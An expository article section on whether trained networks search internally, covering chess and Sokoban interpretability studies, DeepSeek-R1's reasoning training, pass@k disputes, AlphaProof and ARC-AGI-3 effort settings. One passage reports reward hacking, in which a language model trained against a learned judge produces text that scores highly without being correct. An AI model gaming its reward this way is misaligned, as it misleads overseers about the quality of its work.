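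### Tracing one decision in a stronger network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied the stronger Chessformer that Miłosz and colleagues later trained further. They approximated each layer with a large set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. People can often tell what a unit detects, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. By altering individual units, the researchers traced which ones contribute to a move.

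In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop. The network gives this move only a 28.8% probability and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%.

| Intervention | Probability of checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links carrying the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Suppress the units for the bishop's control more strongly | 0.7% |
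| Make h7 appear defended by the enemy rook | 9.3% |
| Switch off the unit that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The interventions show that the network uses sensible information about attack and defence, and that an apparently irrelevant pawn makes it miss the win. But a mate in one takes only one move, so this example cannot show lookahead over several moves. The failure is also unusual, since the network solves 99.9% of mates in one in tests by Miłosz and colleagues. Another example from Lin and colleagues resembles the lookahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

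They also compared the 100 most influential units for each of the network's two preferred moves. The average overlap was 7%, which corresponds to about 13 shared units. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was under 2%. The network therefore seems to process candidate moves largely separately and in parallel, as a search might. Its design encourages this separation, since a move's final score depends only on the activations at its starting and landing squares. But the network could also be scoring each move by recognising patterns, without following the move's consequences.

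### A Sokoban agent that improves with extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of test in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They gave an agent more time to compute and checked whether it solved more Sokoban puzzles. The agent learned from rewards alone and has no model of the game to search with. Its network is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps a memory and updates it repeatedly. The memory has the same layout as the board and carries over from one action to the next. Three layers update it three times before each action.

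After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in mechanism for simulating the future solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On medium levels, its success rate rose by about 5%, although it received no new information and its parameters did not change. A simpler recurrent network did not improve from waiting.

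Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar agent and found that waiting for six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, while waiting for more than 16 reduced it slightly. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it placed the first box about four steps too early when it didn't wait. A hasty push can make a Sokoban level impossible to solve, so even a short delay can help.

Most of the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, the benefit stayed roughly constant on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Only the result on medium levels resembles the predicted fall in the gain from search as an agent improves.

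The agent sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the circles at the start of levels. When they penalized waiting less than walking during training, the agent replaced many of its circles with waiting.

External search still solved more of the hardest levels than internal computation did. A nine-layer version of Guez and colleagues' agent solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

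### Reading and changing the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe took as input only the activations for that square and had just 160 parameters. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead.

Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the agent extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels it dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and built a longer one. They compare this process to a parallel search from both ends.

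Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels to test whether such predictions control behaviour. Their probe for box directions scored 86 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions. It predicted over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate a different direction, the box's movement changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end.

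Other predictions had little influence on the agent's actions. A probe for the agent's own path had an F1 score of 72, but changing that path altered the agent's action in only 7.1% of cases. A probe for the next box to move scored 74, and changing that prediction altered the action in 5.5% of cases. Judged by probe scores alone, these predictions would have seemed almost as important as the box directions.

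Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour by altering its plans, but they did so on 200 handmade levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan in the hard levels, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan to parts of the memory that directly represent the tendency of the agent or a box to move in a particular direction.

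### Fixed layers and repeated layers

Leela's network passes every position, simple or difficult, through 15 layers. A search with 800 simulations can run the network 800 times, for a total of 12,000 layers, and each simulation can use the results of earlier ones. Lookahead inside the network therefore has far fewer steps available than search does.

Miłosz and colleagues tested their Chessformer, which also has 15 layers, on forced mates of different lengths. The network had to find every move, using a separate forward pass for each.

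| Length of the forced mate, in the player's own moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The decline is only partly due to longer puzzles offering more chances for a mistake. After the right first move in a mate in five, at most a mate in four remains. If the network solves these remaining positions as often as other mates in four, it finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same calculation gives 94% for a mate in three. The lower first-move accuracy in longer mates is consistent with a limit on internal lookahead, although long mates may also be less familiar from training.

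Recurrence relaxes the limit. The Sokoban agent has only nine layers of computation per action, but six waiting steps add another 54, and its memory keeps the intermediate results. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a recurrent Sokoban network with two layers starts with a less complete plan than one with four, but catches up over the next few steps. Their solve rates are nearly identical. (Language models can extend their computation in a similar way by writing out a chain of thought.)

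More time doesn't remove every limit, because extra steps only repeat the procedure that the network has learned. Taufeeque and colleagues modified their agent to accept boards larger than the 10×10 ones it had trained on, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. In simple but long zigzag levels, it succeeded on every board up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, no matter how long it waited. A complete search with the correct rules would eventually solve these levels.

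### Learned associations or search

The network could represent future moves in its activations without searching. Leela's network trained on a huge number of positions, so it could have learned to associate certain arrangements of pieces with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4, and to store both moves as parts of one pattern. A probe would then find the rook move, and damaging the information stored at h4 would make the knight move less likely, even if the network did no step-by-step calculation.

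Jenner and colleagues present evidence against the simplest version of this objection. They chose puzzles that a weaker network fails, and they found that the relevant information passes through heads that follow the rules of piece movement. This suggests the network combines general knowledge about the pieces instead of recalling whole positions. But a large collection of learned two-move patterns could produce similar results. None of these chess experiments shows the network following several lines and choosing between them by their outcomes.

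The objection is weaker for Sokoban because the test levels are new and the agent's plan grows longer and more accurate while the board stays the same. This is strong evidence that the agent builds a plan as it plays. But Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by their definition. They found no sign that it assigns values to competing plans, and the extra time it needed did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. The agent may instead repeatedly improve a single plan, which would also explain why it drops blocked routes.

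### What a cached policy stores

A policy that plays without external search is sometimes called a *cached policy*, as if training had stored an answer for every situation. This description fits the overtrained rat but not the Sokoban agent, which has no stored solution for a new level and uses a learned procedure to construct one. Leela's network probably combines learned patterns with a limited amount of lookahead. "Amortised policy" is a better term for both networks, because it implies only that training has reduced the computation needed when the agent acts.

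If a better network needs fewer simulations to reach the same rating, it may judge positions better, or it may look further ahead within its layers. Ratings can't separate these explanations, so a fall in external search doesn't by itself show that lookahead has become less useful. Jenner and colleagues showed that internal lookahead matters in selected puzzles, but these studies didn't measure how much strength Leela's network would lose without it in ordinary games.

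A network that plans internally can also handle some changes that a table of stored answers cannot. The Sokoban agent copes with new arrangements of walls and boxes. But if the rules also let it pull boxes, it would probably need retraining, like the stored policy of Bertsekas's drone.

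## Language models: learned reasoning and explicit search

A language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can use more computation on a hard question without an external search program. This makes the line between a stored policy and search less clear than in board games.

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. One pass through the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

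### Four ways to spend computation on an answer

A direct reply takes the least computation. A 60-layer network that replies in ten tokens would use 600 layers of computation in total.

The model can instead write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the same network runs through 300,000 layers, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

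A program can also sample many complete answers and select one by majority vote, with a checker, or with a learned scoring model. Voting works if the right answer appears more often than any single wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error, as in KataGo's ring positions.

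Tree search treats an unfinished answer as a position in a game and the next step as a move. A value model estimates how likely each unfinished answer is to lead to a correct solution, and the program extends the promising ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Only 11% of complete solutions would be correct, so a program that sampled whole solutions would need about 93 steps on average to produce a correct one. If a perfect value model identified each wrong step immediately, the program could retry just that step and would need only 12.5 steps on average. A less accurate value model would save fewer steps.

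### Chain of thought as a learned policy

A chain of thought comes from an amortised policy, since the network produces each token in one pass and no outside program looks ahead. But the model can still search to some extent within the text, by trying an approach, checking it and going back. Training teaches the model how to deliberate, but it still has to deliberate on each new problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model can learn this from rewards alone. Its researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Training then made each answer more or less probable according to its *advantage*:

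A = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This example leaves out a second reward for using the required format. The method needs no value model, and the reward doesn't depend on how the model reasons.

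The language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers became much longer. In one answer, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides of an equation twice, then broke off and started to recheck its steps. Late in training, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

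Training here produced a better policy that uses more computation when it acts, whereas the simplest version of the argument against search expects training to reduce that computation. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the AIME score further, to 86.7%, so sampling still helped after the model had learned to reason.

The extra reasoning helps more with some questions than others. DeepSeek also made an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base. The final reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3, but it did worse than V3 on a test of factual questions in Chinese, scoring 63.7% to V3's 68.0%. The models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so the gaps in their scores don't measure its effect exactly. Still, it makes sense that working through a problem helps more when the model can derive the answer than when it must already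 know it.

DeepSeek then distilled its large model into smaller ones by training them on reasoning the large model had written. The smaller models learn to write out the reasoning themselves, whereas a chess network trained on the results of a search learns to give the answer without searching.

### One chess model, with and without search

Chess offers a cleaner comparison because the same language model can play with and without a tree search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on game positions written as text. For chess, Stockfish labelled the moves with their chances of winning.

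Given a position and a move, the model writes the new position, lists the legal moves with their values and names the best one. It can therefore replace both the rules and the value network in an MCTS. If the program can't read the model's output, the search avoids that branch. The table gives the model's chess ratings and average time per search.

| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain from search | Time per search |
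|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,923 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 | 40 s |
| 250 | 3,088 | 165 | 114 s |
| 500 | 3,131 | 208 | 187 s |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 234 | 378 s |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 286 | 729 s |

Search was still adding strength at 2,000 simulations, but at that setting one move took 12 minutes. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings with search are not accurate, because they calibrated the scale on fast games that the versions with search would be too slow to play. Their scale also differs from that of Ruoss and colleagues, whose transformer rates 2,926 on the Schultz scale and 2,299 in its original tournament. The gains from search therefore can't be compared directly with the 440 points that Leela gained from 400 simulations.

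Schultz and colleagues also tested the model on other games. The next table compares the model without search to a basic MCTS that uses 100 simulations and random rollouts. To treat all the games alike, the searchless player here reads the model's values in a simpler way, which lowers its chess score by about 50 points.

| Game | Model's lead over basic MCTS, without search | Gain from 500 simulations |
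|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 98 | 347 |
| Hex | 713 | 335 |
| Fischer random chess | 1,213 | 293 |
| Chess | 1,317 | 275 |

Search added least in the game where the model was furthest ahead without it, as we would expect if the argument is right. But this is weak evidence, because Elo gains are hard to compare across games and because in Hex, unlike the other games, a game engine supplied the rules.

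In a second experiment, Schultz and colleagues trained the model on minimax trees written as text, which included the moves to examine, the positions they lead to and the values passed back to the root. The model could then write out such a tree itself and choose a move without an outside search program. In one position, it first rated a losing move highest, then searched one step further along its three best lines and found the only winning move.

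The prompt sets how many moves the search examines in each position and how deep it goes. The same model played better as the search grew, up to four moves per position and a depth of two, which makes a tree of only 20 positions beyond the root. On 5,980 test positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

The model writes this search out in its text output, unlike the possible lookahead inside Leela's layers. The model's play still counts as searchless by the usual definition, even though it gets stronger with a larger search budget.

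### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

DeepSeek tried tree search early in R1's development and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* summarises the company's account of this attempt and of another failed one, which rewarded the model for individual steps.

Step-level rewards failed for several reasons, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Training against a learned judge leads to *reward hacking*, in which the language model finds text that scores highly without being correct. DeepSeek would also have had to keep retraining the judge.

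DeepSeek's tree search over tokens needed a value model to rate unfinished answers, but DeepSeek found it too hard to train one. Without reliable values, the search couldn't produce better training examples, so the cycle of search and training that made AlphaZero stronger never started. An unfinished chain of thought is particularly hard to rate because the model may still notice and correct a mistake. The number of possible continuations is another obstacle, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token sequences.

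R1 is a strong system that doesn't use tree search, but it is not an example of learned values replacing search, because DeepSeek's value estimates were too poor even to guide a search.

Search can still help with training. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds tree search to reinforcement learning, where it helps the model find solutions that ordinary sampling misses. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, with a reported 5.7-fold reduction in computing time. Search plays a similar role in MuZero's training.

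### AlphaProof: search with a formal checker

Formal mathematics removes some of the difficulties that DeepSeek ran into. AlphaProof, a reinforcement-learning system for formal mathematics (Google DeepMind, 2024), writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A network suggests the next steps and estimates how promising the unfinished proof is, and an AlphaZero-style tree search explores the possibilities.

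Each step in a Lean proof is a command that the checker either accepts or rejects. Wrong value estimates may make the search waste time or miss a proof, but they can't make the checker accept a wrong proof. An accepted step may still not lead to a complete proof, so good value estimates remain useful for guiding the search.

AlphaProof and a separate program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. According to Nature Asia (2025), they acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems. The Olympiad result shows that tree search can work with a language model when a checker is available, but not how many problems the network would have solved without the search.

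### What pass@k measures

A checker also makes it possible to measure how much a model could gain from sampling many answers. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random choice of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

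C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, on a hypothetical two-problem test, a model might solve the first problem with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.05 before training. Training might then raise the first probability to 0.60 but reduce the second to zero.

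| Answers allowed per problem | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

In this example, the trained model is four times as likely as the original to solve a problem when each gives one answer, but when each gives 64 answers, the original solves almost every problem and the trained model solves half. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in real models.

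They compared *base models*, which have had no reinforcement learning, with versions trained on checkable rewards like those of R1-Zero. The table shows how one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored on 821 problems outside the training set as it went through this training on mathematics problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 |
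| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 |

The last column shows the most that sampling 256 answers could add with perfect selection. It shrinks as the policy improves, much as the gain from search should. In the first 150 steps, nearly all of the drop comes from better single answers. After that, more than half comes from a fall in pass@256. The gain can therefore shrink because training has made some solutions harder to find, and not only because the model needs fewer attempts.

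Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve with repeated sampling. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely and adds no fundamentally new ones. If so, the training replaces repeated sampling, much as training replaced search in Jones's Hex experiments, but doesn't expand the set of problems the model can solve.

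The training method may be one reason. If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per problem, as in these experiments, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets no correct answer 92% of the time. By contrast, self-play in Go produces a winner in every game, even though it starts from random play. A language model depends on its earlier training to produce sensible text, and Yue and colleagues suggest that this keeps it close to solutions it can already write.

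By contrast, a small model distilled from R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of samples, presumably because the training examples contained solutions that the base model would rarely have produced.

### Disputes over the finding

Pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that lucky guesses explain much of the base models' apparent advantage. It introduces a stricter measure that requires both the reasoning and the answer to be right. Reinforcement learning improved scores on this measure at every number of samples.

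Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model to 23. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. So guessing may explain part of the effect in mathematics, but it is a poor explanation for the programming results.

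The loss of solvable problems also varies with the training method. Six algorithms were compared, apparently after about 150 training steps. Models trained with three of them had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the 821 problems, and all six did on an easier test. Generating 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also improved results when many samples were drawn, though the base model still overtook the trained one. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change this.

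Later papers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems. This is plausible because suitable problems would give the model some correct answers to learn from. By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning mainly activates abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the much larger systems of 2026.

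A high pass@k score is also useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer among the attempts. In programming or formal proof, a checker may do this. For most other questions, a trained model that gives the right answer 28% of the time is more useful than a base model that gives it at least once in 256 attempts.

### Effort settings in 2026

Many models now have a setting that controls how much they reason. If better training reduces the need for deliberation, the difference in scores between low and high effort should shrink from one generation to the next. This comparison is informative only if scores are well away from both zero and 100%, because near those limits every setting scores about the same.

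ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games, is a useful test because players get no instructions and must discover the rules. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six effort settings and with two *harnesses*, the programs that connect the model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

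| Effort | Score, Standard | Total cost, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, the highest effort setting scored 45 points more than low effort and 27 more than no effort. The gains shrink at higher settings, from 16 points between medium and high to 3 between the top two. This leveling off is typical, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. ARC Prize does not explain why low effort scored below no effort.

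A higher effort setting doesn't always increase total computation. Maximum effort cost the least on the Standard harness, perhaps because better decisions let the model finish the games in fewer turns.

With the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort seems to make little difference, but every score is close to 100%, so it might matter on harder games. Using this harness, which preserves earlier work, raised the score from 35% to 97% even with no reasoning effort. The model could reuse what it had found out about a game instead of working it out again at each turn. On games solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Stored results therefore replaced a good deal of deliberation, although the model had obtained them during the same game and not in training.

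Earlier models in the same line scored far lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the official harness. If this was Sol's best setting, its settings differed by at most 7.8 points, compared with 45 for Astra. More effort therefore helps more on this test than it used to, but largely because the older models could solve almost nothing at any setting.

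Changes to the harness can hide the effect of the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that preserving reasoning and compressing the history roughly tripled Sol's score at maximum effort. Comparing an old model on one harness with a new model on another would mix gains from the harness with gains from better training.

Effort makes much less difference on another test that isn't saturated. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports a top score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.1 points above its competitor Claude Fable 5. At medium effort, the lead is 11.4 points, so moving from medium to the best setting added only 1.7 points. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't cover low effort or an earlier generation.

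These results don't show that the benefit of effort has shrunk. Astra gains a lot from more effort on the Standard harness, and Sol gains little above medium effort on a different test. To see a trend, evaluators would have to run several generations of models at the same settings on the same tasks, with scores in the middle of the range.

### Search programs that the model writes

Explicit search has also returned in the *refinement loop*, which searches through possible programs by repeatedly revising a program for a particular task. People designed this procedure around the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the main theme of the 2025 competition. The competition used ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, and the best entry scored 24%.

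In another ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could write and run its own code. It wrote search algorithms, planners and models of the games. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and the guards' movements. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. The decision to search and the design of the search both came from the learned policy.
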